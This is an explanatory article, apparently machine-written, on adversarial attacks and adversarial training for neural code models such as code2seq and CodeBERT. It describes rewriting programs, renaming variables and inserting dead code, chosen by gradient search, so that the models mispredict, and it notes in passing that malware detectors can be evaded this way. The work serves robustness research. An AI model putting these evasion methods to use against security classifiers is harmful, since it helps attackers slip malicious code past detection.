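# Adversarial training of neural code models against worst-case program transformations

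## What is adversarial training of a code model?

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network more reliable by training it on inputs altered to make it fail. For a code model, these inputs are programs. A search procedure rewrites each training program in the permitted way that most worsens the current network's prediction, and the network then trains on the rewritten program with the same correct answer. The goal is a model whose output stays the same when someone rewrites code without changing what it does.

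Ordinary code models often lack this stability. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) gives a small Java example. A method goes through a list, compares each element with a target object, and returns the position of the first match, or −1 if there is none. The model code2seq, which predicts a method's name from its body, correctly outputs `indexOfTarget`. But when the method also prints "Begin search" at the start and "Found" at the match, code2seq outputs `search`, even though the method returns the same result. This is still a passable name, and it probably came from the first logged string. However, a developer using such a model to navigate unfamiliar code would not want its descriptions to depend on log messages.

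Adding the log lines is a semantics-preserving transformation, a rewrite that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. Strictly, the new version also prints something, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues count print statements as harmless. The naming tool's weakness would be a security problem in a malware detector, because an attacker could rewrite a malicious program until the detector labels it safe. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) classifies such attacks as evasion attacks, which change the input to a trained model, as opposed to poisoning attacks, which tamper with its training.

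### How the models read code

The simplest approach treats a program as text. A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model, a design from machine translation, takes in the program's tokens (keywords, names, brackets and operators) in order. An encoder turns each token into a vector that also carries information about the surrounding tokens, and a decoder outputs the answer piece by piece. In the seq2seq model that Ramakrishnan and colleagues use, the encoder is an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, and compound names are split into subtokens, so that `ArrayList` becomes `Array` and `List`. In *code2seq*, Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018) found that this splitting improved the score on method naming by about 10 points out of 100.

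Code2vec and code2seq start from the syntax tree instead. A parser turns the program into a tree whose leaves hold names and constants and whose inner nodes represent constructs such as loops, conditions and declarations. Exactly one path connects any two leaves. *Code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) represents a method as an unordered bag of these paths, each stored with the values at its two ends. The network turns each path into a vector, gives it a weight (its "attention"), and sums the weighted vectors into a single code vector. It then uses that vector to predict a whole name from a fixed list. Code2seq, by largely the same team, samples 200 paths per method, encodes each one node by node with an LSTM, and outputs the name one subtoken at a time, so it can assemble a name that never occurred in training.

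*Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) adds edges to the syntax tree. Some link each token to the next. Others link a variable to the places where the program may last have read or written it, or an assigned variable to the variables in the expression that supplies its value. A gated graph neural network (GGNN) then processes the graph in rounds. Every node starts with a vector computed from its label and, for variables, its type. In each round, it sends its neighbours a message, a linear function of its current vector with separate weights for each type of edge. It then updates its vector from the sum of the messages it receives. The paper uses eight rounds, so a node's final vector can depend on anything within eight edges of it.

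CodeBERT returns to plain tokens but is trained much more extensively. It is a transformer, like current language models, but much smaller, with 125 million weights. In *CodeBERT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) first trained it on 2.1 million functions paired with their documentation and 6.4 million functions without any, in six programming languages. This stage, called pre-training, needs no hand-made labels because the network learns by filling in masked tokens and spotting tokens that a simpler model has swapped in. To use CodeBERT for a particular task, people then train it further on labelled examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning.

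All of these designs take names directly as input. Renaming one variable changes every token where it occurs, every tree path that ends at it, and the starting vector of every graph node that carries its name, even though the program behaves the same.

### The tasks

Researchers usually score method-name prediction, the task in the opening example, by F1 over subtokens, which gives credit for partly correct names. If a model outputs `indexOf` for `indexOfTarget`, both of its subtokens are correct (precision 1), but one of the three in the correct name is missing (recall 2/3), so F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.8. The answer `search` shares no subtoken with the correct name and scores 0. Papers tend to report F1 multiplied by 100.

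In type inference, the model assigns a type, such as number or string, to variables and expressions. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) gives the example of a short function that receives a colour code as a string in the parameter `hex`. Renaming `hex` to `color` changes the predicted type of the parameter to number and that of a `substring` call on it to boolean, though both should be string. Two other predictions in the function stay correct, but the model's confidence in them falls sharply. Because one program contains many positions to label, a single renaming can cause several wrong predictions.

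In the VarMisuse task, which aims to find misused variables, a network receives a program with one variable use blanked out and has to pick the right variable from those in scope whose type fits. Allamanis and colleagues found a misused variable in RavenDB, an open-source C# project. A test checked that `clazz` was not null, fetched a second object named `first`, and then checked `clazz` again instead of `first`. The mistake is easy to miss because the code compiles. An attack can also make a model choose the wrong variable. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), Yefet, Alon and Yahav renamed a local variable from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, and a GGNN then chose `SourceType` over the correct `DestinationType` in a different method.

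Clone detection means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The *code2seq* paper by Alon and colleagues contains a good example, though it uses it for another purpose. Two methods count how often a character occurs in a string, but one checks every position in a `for` loop and the other jumps from match to match in a `do-while` loop. A clone detector should classify them as equivalent, even after someone renames the variables in one of them.

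### The training objective

Write *x* for a program, *y* for the correct answer, *w* for the network's weights, and *L*(*w*, *x*, *y*) for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct answer less probability. *E* is the average over programs and their answers. *Q* is the set of rewrites the attacker may use, and *q*(*x*) is the program after rewrite *q*. The two kinds of training then have these goals:

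Ordinary training:

$$\min_w \; E\,[\,L(w, x, y)\,]$$

Adversarial training:

$$\min_w \; E\,[\,\max_{q \in Q} L(w, q(x), y)\,]$$

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss on the original programs. Adversarial training instead minimises the average loss on the permitted version of each program that gives the highest loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets out this min-max objective for images. It describes the inner maximisation as the problem of attacking a given network and the outer minimisation as the problem of training a robust one.

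Both formulas use the same *y*, which is valid only if *y* remains the correct answer after every rewrite in *Q*. This is why rewrites that preserve behaviour are of interest. The size of *Q* also matters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the attacker apply a sequence of *k* transformations, and a larger *k* makes the attacker stronger.

The formula is attractive because a low worst-case loss on a program guarantees that nothing in *Q* can make the model's prediction for that program much worse. But the guarantee doesn't cover anything outside *Q*, and it requires the true maximum, which the search normally only approximates for code.

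In a toy example with invented numbers, a method adds up the elements of an array and keeps the running sum in a variable named `total`. The correct method name is `sum`. The attacker may leave the variable alone or rename it `result` or `maxSeen`. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to `sum`.

| Variable name | Probability of `sum` | Loss | Loss after one update on `maxSeen` |
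|---|---|---|---|
| `total` (unmodified) | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| `result` | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| `maxSeen` | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.36 |

Ordinary training uses the `total` version, where the loss is already low, so the weights hardly change and the model still does badly on `maxSeen`. Adversarial training computes its update on `maxSeen`, where the loss is 3.00. Random augmentation trains on randomly transformed copies without searching for the worst one. In this example, it would pick `maxSeen` a third of the time, and the average loss would be 1.24. With thousands of possible names, the chance of picking a damaging one depends on how rare such names are.

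The last column shows why one search isn't enough. Once the network has learned to handle `maxSeen`, the worst version is `result`, so the next round of adversarial training trains on that. One-off adversarial fine-tuning would keep training on `maxSeen`, because it generates adversarial programs only once, against a fixed model.

### How researchers score robustness

The clean score is a model's accuracy or F1 on unmodified test programs. The robust score is the same measure after a stated attack has modified each program. The attack needs to be stated because almost any model scores well against a weak one, and a better search can only lower the score. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack makes wrong.

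These measures can rank models differently. Suppose two models are tested on 100 programs. Model A gets 60 right on clean code and 40 under attack, a drop of 20. Model B gets 45 right on clean code and 35 under attack, a drop of 10. B's attack success rate is also lower, at 10 out of 45 (22%) against 20 out of 60 (33%) for A. B looks more robust by both measures, yet it gives fewer correct answers than A under attack. A model that outputs `get` for every method has a drop of zero and an attack success rate of zero, even though it is useless. For accuracy, the robust score equals the clean score times one minus the attack success rate, provided the attack never turns a wrong answer right.

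Not all papers use these terms in the same way. Yefet and colleagues define "robustness" as the share of originally correct predictions that remain correct under attack, so their figure of 6% for an undefended code2vec corresponds to an attack success rate of 94%. They test only on programs that the original model gets right, so its clean F1 in their comparison is 100 by construction and doesn't measure how well code2vec names methods in general.

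### From images to code

Adversarial training comes from image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues had found that changes too small to see could make a network mislabel a picture. They tried training on a mixture of clean and altered pictures, but each altered picture required a slow optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a faster method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. This let them generate new adversarial images as the network changed, and they trained with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses. On handwritten digits, the error rate under this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later replaced the single shift with many small steps and trained on the min-max objective, without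 a separate term for clean images.

Work on code followed in 2019 and 2020. Yefet and colleagues developed a gradient-based attack on code2vec and graph networks. The October 2020 version of their paper also tests adversarial training, adding a clean loss and an adversarial loss much as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted the min-max objective and describe their method as the first adversarial-training method for neural models of code. (Their paper was formally published two years later at the software-engineering conference SANER, with the first two authors in the other order, as Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022).) Bielik and Vechev worked on type inference at about the same time.

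The method used for images has to be adapted for code because a variable name can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Software usually stores a name as its position in a vocabulary list, and the gradient of the loss with respect to a list position is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker needs some other way to use gradients. Single changes also have larger effects in code. In one of Yefet and colleagues' examples, code2vec predicts the name `sort` for a sorting method with 98.54% probability. Renaming the method's variable `array` to `ttypes` changes the prediction to `contains`, with 99.97% probability.

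Anyone who compares two versions of a program can see an edit, even if it only renames a variable or adds a print statement. Changes to an image can be too small to notice. In a well-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, each pixel shifts by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore require the rewritten program to behave the same as the original, but not to look the same. This limit is much looser, since adding a lot of dead code doesn't change a program's behavior. Yefet and colleagues tighten it by allowing only one change per program, either one renamed variable or one unused declaration.

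## What is the attacker allowed to change in a program?

A robust score applies only to a particular list of permitted rewrites, the set *Q* in the training objective. For example, one defence that Yefet and colleagues tried replaces every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol before the program is passed to code2vec. No renaming can then change the prediction, so the model is perfectly robust to renaming, but an attacker who may also insert print statements can still add a misleading string. Papers differ a good deal in which rewrites they permit, so a robust score from one paper is weak evidence about a model from another unless the lists match.

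### Eight rewrites and their separate effects

Ramakrishnan and colleagues allow the attacker eight rewrites of single methods in Java and Python. The table shows the Java versions, with `HOLE` marking a name or string that the attacker chooses. The researchers tested each rewrite alone on a Java dataset, attacking two ordinarily trained models, seq2seq and code2seq. They first filled the hole at random, then used the gradient of the loss to pick a damaging word. Without an attack, F1 was 37.8 for seq2seq and 41.4 for code2seq.

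| Rewrite | Resulting code | F1 points lost by seq2seq (random / gradient) | F1 points lost by code2seq (random / gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a print statement | `System.out.println("HOLE");` | 2.7 / 6.1 | 3.8 / 10.2 |
| Wrap the body in try/catch | `try { ... } catch (Exception HOLE) { throw HOLE; }` | 2.5 / 9.4 | 1.4 / 7.8 |
| Add dead code | `if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }` | 4.0 / 7.7 | 1.4 / 2.9 |
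| Rename a parameter | `HOLE` wherever the parameter occurs | 0.3 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | `HOLE` wherever the variable occurs | 0.3 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| Rename a field | `this.HOLE` | 2.3 / 5.4 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Replace `true` or `false` | `("HOLE" == "HOLE")` for `true` | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop by one step | a copy of the loop body, no hole | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

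Much of the damage comes from the word a transformation inserts. Adding a print statement lowers code2seq's score by 3.8 points when the string is random and by 10.2 when the attacker chooses it, although the two programs have the same structure. For wrapping code in a try/catch, the drop is 1.4 points with a random word and 7.8 with a chosen one. Unrolling a loop changes the structure without adding a new word and has little effect on its own, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that it makes other transformations more damaging when combined with them.

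The figures are averages over all test methods, which probably makes some rewrites look weaker than they are, since a method without a `while` loop or a `true` has nothing to unroll or replace. Different methods are also vulnerable to different rewrites. When the attacker can pick the worst of the eight rewrites for each method, code2seq falls to 24.6, a loss of 16.8 points, which is much larger than the loss in any single row.

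### Sketches, holes and the budget

A rewrite with a hole stands for thousands of programs at once. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such an unfinished program a sketch. Here is one for a method that adds up an array, after an attacker has added dead code and wrapped the body in try/catch:

```java
try {
    if (false) { int HOLE_1 = 0; }
    int total = 0;
    for (int v : values) total += v;
    return total;
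} catch (Exception HOLE_2) { throw HOLE_2; }
```

The models in these experiments have an input vocabulary of 15,000 entries, so there are about 225 million ways to fill the two holes. (The attacker has to put different words in different holes.) In symbols, let *t*₁, ..., *t*ₖ be the rewrites and *r*₁, ..., *r*ₖ the words that fill their holes. The attacked program is then

$$q(x) = t_k(r_k, \ldots\, t_2(r_2, t_1(r_1, x)))$$

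and the sketch is the same expression with the *r*'s left blank. This separates the choice of rewrites, which the attacker can enumerate, from the choice of words, for which gradients help.

The budget *k* is the number of rewrites in the sequence. With eight kinds of rewrite, there are 8 possible sequences for *k* = 1 and 32,768 for *k* = 5. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried only ten random sequences of length five, but with gradient-chosen words this cut the F1 of the ordinary code2seq model from 41.4 to 15.5. If a method has several local variables, the software randomly picks which one to rename, so their attacker can choose the new name but not the variable.

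Yefet and colleagues allow the attacker one change. Bielik and Vechev's attack modifies a random share of the positions in a program, and at test time it tries 1,300 modified versions for each prediction. "Robust to renaming" can therefore mean robust to anything from one new name to new names for most of a program.

### A narrower set and a wider one

Yefet and colleagues chose to rename variables and add unused declarations because software can do both without analysing what the program does. They also check that a new name doesn't collide with an existing one. Swapping two statements would require more analysis, because it is safe only if neither depends on the other. In their example, adding the line `int upperhexdigits;` to the end of the sorting method from the previous section is enough to make code2vec predict the name `escape` with a probability of 100%.

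Bielik and Vechev allow label-preserving transformations, which can change what a program does as long as the correct label stays the same. For type inference, their attacker can rename variables and object fields, add unused expressions, give a function a new parameter or pass an extra argument in a call. It can also replace `2` with `7`, `"get"` with `"load"` or `true` with `false`. Replacing `2` with `7` changes what the program computes, but both are numbers, so the correct type is the same. Bielik and Vechev argue that requiring unchanged behaviour would be needlessly strict for many tasks.

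Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. If a function `twice` returns `2 * x`, changing the 2 to a 7 leaves all the types correct. But `twice` is now the wrong name, and a clone detector should no longer match the function with one that returns `x + x`. In C, the same edit to an array index could cause a memory error and so change the correct answer for a vulnerability detector. One could still train on such a program with a corrected label, but Bielik and Vechev point out that finding this label would mean running a static analysis or the program itself, which takes a lot of computation.

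In VarMisuse, the answer is a variable, so Yefet and colleagues rename only variables other than the correct answer and the wrong answer they want the model to predict.

### Does the program still behave the same?

Some of the rewrites that Ramakrishnan and colleagues use don't quite preserve behaviour. For example, if a command-line tool passes its results to another program as text, the extra line from an inserted print statement could break the other program.

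Renaming a field is riskier. The rewrite changes only one method, but the class declares the field elsewhere and other methods may use it, so a Java class will usually no longer compile. In Python, the code may still run but silently give wrong results. For example, if a method that used to update `self.total` now sets `self.maxSeen`, the other methods keep reading the old value. Renaming a parameter is safe in Java, but in Python it breaks any call that passes the argument by name.

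How much it matters that the changed program still works depends on the purpose of the attack. Someone trying to get malware past a detector needs the malware to keep working. When the goal is to train a model to name methods, a change that breaks the link between a method and the rest of its class seems tolerable as long as the old name still fits the method.

Faulty rewrites are common elsewhere too. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) collected 28 publications with 94 transformations that were supposed to preserve behaviour. They ran the shared code for 39 of these, from four toolkits, on C and C++ functions and inspected up to 20 results for each. They rejected 23 of the 39 because they found cases where the transformation had changed the function's behaviour.

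One bad result was enough to reject a transformation, so the 59% is not the share of rewritten programs that were wrong. Twenty results are also too few to catch rare errors in the 16 transformations that passed. The four toolkits did not include the code of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, so the finding is a reason to check their rewrites but not evidence that they fail.

The transformations that passed were often mild. Only four of them applied to every function, and these altered whitespace, comments and dead code. Even so, the 16 transformations changed 49% of the predictions of two vulnerability detectors. Neither detector was strong, with an accuracy of about 64% on a dataset where 54% of the functions have no vulnerability. But the result suggests that faulty rewrites aren't the only reason code models appear fragile.

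Researchers mostly use the rewrites that are least likely to break a program. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers with 121 transformations between them. Renaming appears in 86.5% of the papers and dead code in 64.5%, but changes to library calls appear in only 6%. Asgari and colleagues attribute this preference to convenience as well as safety, and warn that it may hide weaknesses that only more complex changes would expose. They also want researchers to report how many of their transformed programs compile.

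### Does the correct answer survive?

When the task is to predict a method's name, a rewrite can preserve the method's behaviour and still change the right answer. For example, `area` is a good name for a method that takes `width` and `height` and returns `width * height`. If an attacker renames the parameters to `price` and `quantity`, the method computes the same numbers, but a good name is now `totalCost`. The attack counts as a success if the model outputs `totalCost`, even though that is a sensible prediction for the new code. Adversarial training would then push the model back towards `area`, which nobody would guess from the new code alone.

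Log messages are the same kind of evidence. Developers usually write them to describe what the code is doing, so it is reasonable for a model to use them. Asgari and colleagues accept renaming as a fair way to evaluate models on tasks such as generating unit tests, where names shouldn't matter. For method-name prediction, they recommend other transformations, because names are crucial to that task and changing them confounds the test.

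One can argue that because the rewritten code still computes the same thing, a model that had learned what code does would give the same answer. I find this convincing for the sorting method, because the loops compare neighbouring elements and swap them whatever the array is called, and no reader would name it `contains`. The argument also works for clone detection, where behaviour determines the correct answer. It is much weaker for short methods in which the names inside the code carry most of the meaning. Ramakrishnan and colleagues score every rewritten method against its original name, so some of the losses in the table may come from methods for which that name was no longer the best one.

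### Do the new names have to look natural?

Some attacks choose names that no developer would. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi et al., 2022) gives the example of a C function that checks whether a buffer is empty. An earlier attack, MHM, which draws names from a large fixed collection, renames the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The program works as before, but a reviewer would probably object to the name. The paper cites a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which bad names or broken coding conventions accounted for 21.7% of patch rejections.

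The ALERT attack renames variables, for example from `buffer` to `queue`. It masks the parts of a variable's name and has CodeBERT or a related model suggest replacements that fit the surrounding code. It then ranks these by how close their vectors are to those of the original name, and keeps the 30 closest. This ranking matters because a name can look natural and still mislead. For example, `price` and `quantity` are ordinary names for two numbers that a program multiplies, even if the numbers represent something else. ALERT renames only local variables, and it skips any that share a name with a field.

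To test the result, Yang and colleagues showed four programmers 100 short C snippets and had them rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the new name looked natural and preserved the original meaning. ALERT averaged about 4 and MHM about 2 (the paper gives MHM's average as both 1.86 and 2.18). The study was small, but the gap is large and all four programmers rated ALERT higher. Even with its restricted choice of names, ALERT overturned 53.6% of CodeBERT's correct predictions on vulnerability detection.

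Rewrites of a program's structure can look odd as well. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), human annotators judged 58.8% of semantics-preserving transformations natural and 19.3% unnatural, and disagreed about the rest. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) instead measured naturalness automatically, using the cross-entropy of the code, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. They found that their 11 transformations did not make the code less natural. This takes less work than asking people, but it can't replace checking the program's behaviour, since buggy code can look ordinary.

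Requiring natural names also shrinks the set *Q*, so the same model can get a higher robust score against natural names than against arbitrary ones without being any more robust.

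## How is the worst-case version of a program found?

The inner maximisation keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the permitted rewrite with the highest, or nearly the highest, loss.

### The size of the search

If an attacker has |*T*| kinds of rewrite and may apply *k* of them in a row, there are |*T*|ᵏ possible sequences. Eight kinds of rewrite give 32,768 sequences for *k* = 5 and about a billion for *k* = 10. Renaming adds far more options, because an attacker who renames all *n* parameters of a method has roughly |*V*|ⁿ choices, where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. With 15,000 words and three parameters, that is 3.4 trillion versions of one method. Testing them all at 10,000 per second would take almost eleven years, and the answer would be out of date as soon as training changed the model's weights.

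Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is PSPACE-hard, so no algorithm is likely to avoid this difficulty in general. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, and most computer scientists believe that the hardest of these take exponential time. Finding an adversarial example for an image network is NP-complete, so it is no harder than the problem for code and probably easier.

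The proof starts from a PSPACE-complete problem about finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Given several automata, the problem is to decide whether there is a string that all of them accept.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn this into an attack by constructing a program with one variable per automaton, which holds that automaton's current state. One rewrite takes a letter as its parameter and replaces each stored state with the state its automaton would move to on that letter. A second rewrite does nothing, so shorter strings count too. The loss is 1 if all the variables hold accepting states and 0 otherwise. A sequence of rewrites corresponds to a string, and the maximum loss is 1 exactly when there is a string that every automaton accepts.

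For example, suppose that one automaton accepts strings with an odd number of a's and another accepts strings that end in b:

```
s1 = "even";  s2 = "other";    // original program
s1 = "odd";   s2 = "other";    // after the rewrite with letter a
s1 = "odd";   s2 = "b";        // after the rewrite with letter b
```

Both variables now hold accepting states, so the attack has succeeded with the string "ab". This case is easy, but *m* automata with *n* states each can have *n*ᵐ combined states, and the shortest solution can be very long.

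The rewrite in this proof changes the values that a program assigns, which would normally change its behaviour, so the theorem is about program transformations in general, not only semantics-preserving ones. Making the variables unused would probably fix this. A bigger limitation in practice is that the proof needs sequences of up to *n*ᵐ rewrites, while the attacks in experiments use one or five. For real attacks, the eleven-year calculation is a better reason to accept an approximate answer.

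### Using gradients to choose a name

Most of the strongest attacks use gradients to choose names. Software usually stores a name as its position in a list, which has no useful gradient, so Yefet and colleagues represent the name as a one-hot vector *v*, with one entry for each name in the vocabulary. The entry for the current name is 1 and all others are 0. Multiplying *v* by the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per name, gives the same result as looking up the name's row, so the network's output doesn't change. But the loss now has a gradient with respect to every entry of *v*.

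An attacker who wants any wrong answer takes a step that raises the loss and then picks the name with the largest entry:

$$v' = v + \eta\,\nabla_v L(w, x, y), \qquad \text{new name} = \arg\max_j v'_j$$

Here *η* is the step size. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, that answer replaces *y* in the loss, and the step goes in the opposite direction to lower the loss.

The step works because of how the gradient relates to the embeddings. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding vector of the current name, and let *m*ⱼ be the embedding of name *j*. Entry *j* of the gradient is then the dot product of *m*ⱼ and *g*. If the attacker replaces name *i* with name *j*, the embedding changes by *m*ⱼ − *m*ᵢ, and the loss changes by approximately

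$$(m_j - m_i)\cdot g = (\nabla_v L)_j - (\nabla_v L)_i$$

One backward pass through the network therefore gives an estimate for all 15,000 names at once. Testing them individually would take 15,000 forward passes.

A variable usually occurs several times, and all its occurrences have to get the same new name. Ramakrishnan and colleagues handle this by averaging the gradient over the occurrences. Take the earlier method with the variable `total`, and suppose that the vocabulary has only four names. With invented numbers, the gradients could look like this:

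| Name | At the declaration | At the update in the loop | At the return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` (current) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| `result` | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| `maxSeen` | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| `index` | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The current vector is *v* = (1, 0, 0, 0). With *η* = 1, the step gives *v*′ = (1.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7). The largest entry still belongs to `total`, so the name stays the same. To change the name, the step must be large enough to outweigh the current name's initial value of 1. With *η* = 10, the step gives (2, 2, 6, 7), and the attack replaces `total` with `index`.

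This is a poor choice because the gradient only describes how the loss changes for very small movements away from the embedding of `total`, while a new name is a jump to a different embedding. The next table compares the estimated losses with the true ones. Each estimate is the original loss of 0.22 plus the predicted changes at all three occurrences. For `index`, that is 0.22 + 3 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 2.02.

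| New name | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| `result` | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| `maxSeen` | 1.72 | 3.00 |
| `index` | 2.02 | 0.36 |

The estimate for `result` is good, but the one for `index` is far too high. An attacker can correct for this by running the network once with each of the top two candidates. The loss is 0.36 with `index` and 3.00 with `maxSeen`, so the attacker keeps `maxSeen`. This takes two forward passes, far fewer than testing a whole vocabulary would.

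### Repeating the step

DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), the attack by Yefet and colleagues, combines these steps into a breadth-first search. The search's width is the number of top candidates it tries after each gradient step, and its depth is the maximum number of consecutive steps. DAMP renames the variable to each candidate and runs the model. If the prediction becomes wrong, it stops. Otherwise, it computes a new gradient at each candidate and continues from there. On code2vec, Yefet and colleagues use a width and depth of two, so the search tests at most 2 + 4 = 6 new names.

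To attack with dead code, DAMP adds an unused variable with a random name at the end of the method and then searches for a better name in the same way.

For code2vec, the new name has to come from the model's vocabulary. The graph networks that Yefet and colleagues attack, a GGNN and GNN-FiLM, build the representation of a name from its characters. For these, DAMP computes gradients for individual characters and can produce any string, such as `scsqbhj` in the example from the first section. GNN-FiLM is a variant in which the message along an edge depends on the receiving node as well as the sending one.

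The table shows the share of originally correct predictions that stayed correct when any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. The random attacks had the same number of tries as DAMP.

| Model and attack | Random names | DAMP |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec, renaming | 34.10% | 6.00% |
| code2vec, unused declaration | 54.90% | 21.83% |
| GGNN, renaming | 96.24% | 57.99% |
| GNN-FiLM, renaming | 95.56% | 83.55% |

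A handful of random names is enough to flip about two thirds of code2vec's correct predictions. On GGNN, random strings have almost no effect, and most of the attack's success comes from using the gradient. Renaming an existing variable works better than adding an unused one, probably because it changes the code in several places.

Code2vec and the graph networks do very different tasks, so these figures don't show that graph networks are inherently more robust. Code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, so there are many wrong answers close to the right one. The graph networks do the VarMisuse task, where they choose among two to five variables, and the attacker isn't allowed to rename the correct one. Yefet and colleagues also point out that code2vec is a shallower network with far more weights. Comparing the two graph networks is more informative because they do the same task.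 GNN-FiLM kept far more of its predictions than GGNN, even though DAMP could take ten steps against GNN-FiLM and only three against GGNN. Yefet and colleagues suggest that GNN-FiLM may rely more on the program's structure and less on names.

Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder, and how much harder depends on the target name. By renaming a variable, DAMP could make code2vec predict `mergeFrom` for about 90% of methods, but `clear` for only 17%. For four of the ten target names, a much simpler method did better. It counts how often each variable name occurs in training methods with the target name, and picks the variable name most strongly associated with that target. For the target `run`, this worked on 59% of methods, against 48% for DAMP. So the gradient partly reflects statistical associations between variable names and method names, which an attacker can also find by counting.

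### Choosing the rewrites as well as the words

DAMP considers one kind of change at a time. To search over all eight of their rewrites, Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine enumeration with gradients. For a program *x*, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the unmodified program as the worst version so far.
2. Take a sequence of *k* rewrites and apply it without choosing any words. This gives a sketch.
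3. Put a temporary placeholder token in each hole, compute the gradient of the loss, and fill each hole with the word that has the highest value after the gradient step. Different holes must get different words.
4. Run the network on the completed program. If its loss is higher than that of the worst version so far, keep it instead.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other sequence, then return the worst version.

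For a single rewrite, this means eight sketches per program. The algorithm tests each completed sketch on the actual network, so the comparison between them is exact. But the words that complete each sketch are only a first-order guess. Ramakrishnan and colleagues take one gradient step and use only the top candidate, so their attack would make the mistake with `index` in the example above.

The following F1 scores for ordinarily trained models on a Java dataset show how much each part of the search contributes:

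| Attack | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Worst single rewrite, random words | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Worst single rewrite, gradient-chosen words | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| Worst of ten sequences of five, random words | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| Worst of ten sequences of five, gradient-chosen words | 11.5 | 15.5 |

For code2seq, one rewrite with a well-chosen word does about as much damage as five rewrites with random words. For seq2seq, the extra rewrites matter more. Five rewrites with well-chosen words do much more damage to both models. The pattern is similar on the other datasets. On a second Java dataset, for instance, the strongest attack cut seq2seq's score from 32.3 to 9.8.

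The attack with five rewrites samples only ten sequences per program because testing more would take too long. Generating and testing ten versions of each of 20,000 test programs takes about three hours with code2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried larger samples on a seq2seq model already trained for robustness. Its F1 was 37.8 without an attack, 29.7 with ten sequences, 28.5 with twenty and 27.4 with fifty. They conclude that the attack's strength saturates quickly. The gains do shrink, but fifty sequences are only 0.15% of the possible sequences, and random sampling would probably miss a few exceptionally damaging ones. The reported scores for five rewrites are therefore best read as upper limits on the model's score in the true worst case.

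### Choosing where to make the change

Neither search chooses the place to attack very carefully. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, for example, pick the variable at random. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, include the choice of place in the optimisation. They use the word "site" for each place where a transformation can apply. In their example, a short Python function has five sites: two variables that the attacker can rename, and three positions for a new print statement.

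Let *P* be the program as a list of one-hot token vectors. For each position *i*, a variable *z*ᵢ is 1 if the attacker changes that position and 0 if not, and a one-hot vector *u*ᵢ gives the new token. The attacked program is

$$P' = (1 - z)\cdot P + z\cdot u$$

If *z*ᵢ is 0, the original token stays, and if it is 1, the token from *u*ᵢ replaces it. All occurrences of a variable count as one site and change together. The attacker may select at most *k* sites, so *k* here counts sites rather than successive rewrites.

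This is again a huge combinatorial problem if only zeros and ones are allowed. Srikant and colleagues relax it by allowing any value between 0 and 1. A position can then be, say, 70% `total` and 30% `maxSeen`. No such program exists, but the network can still process the mixture because it only multiplies the vector by the embedding matrix. The attacker can then improve *z* and *u* by small gradient steps, much as in attacks on images.

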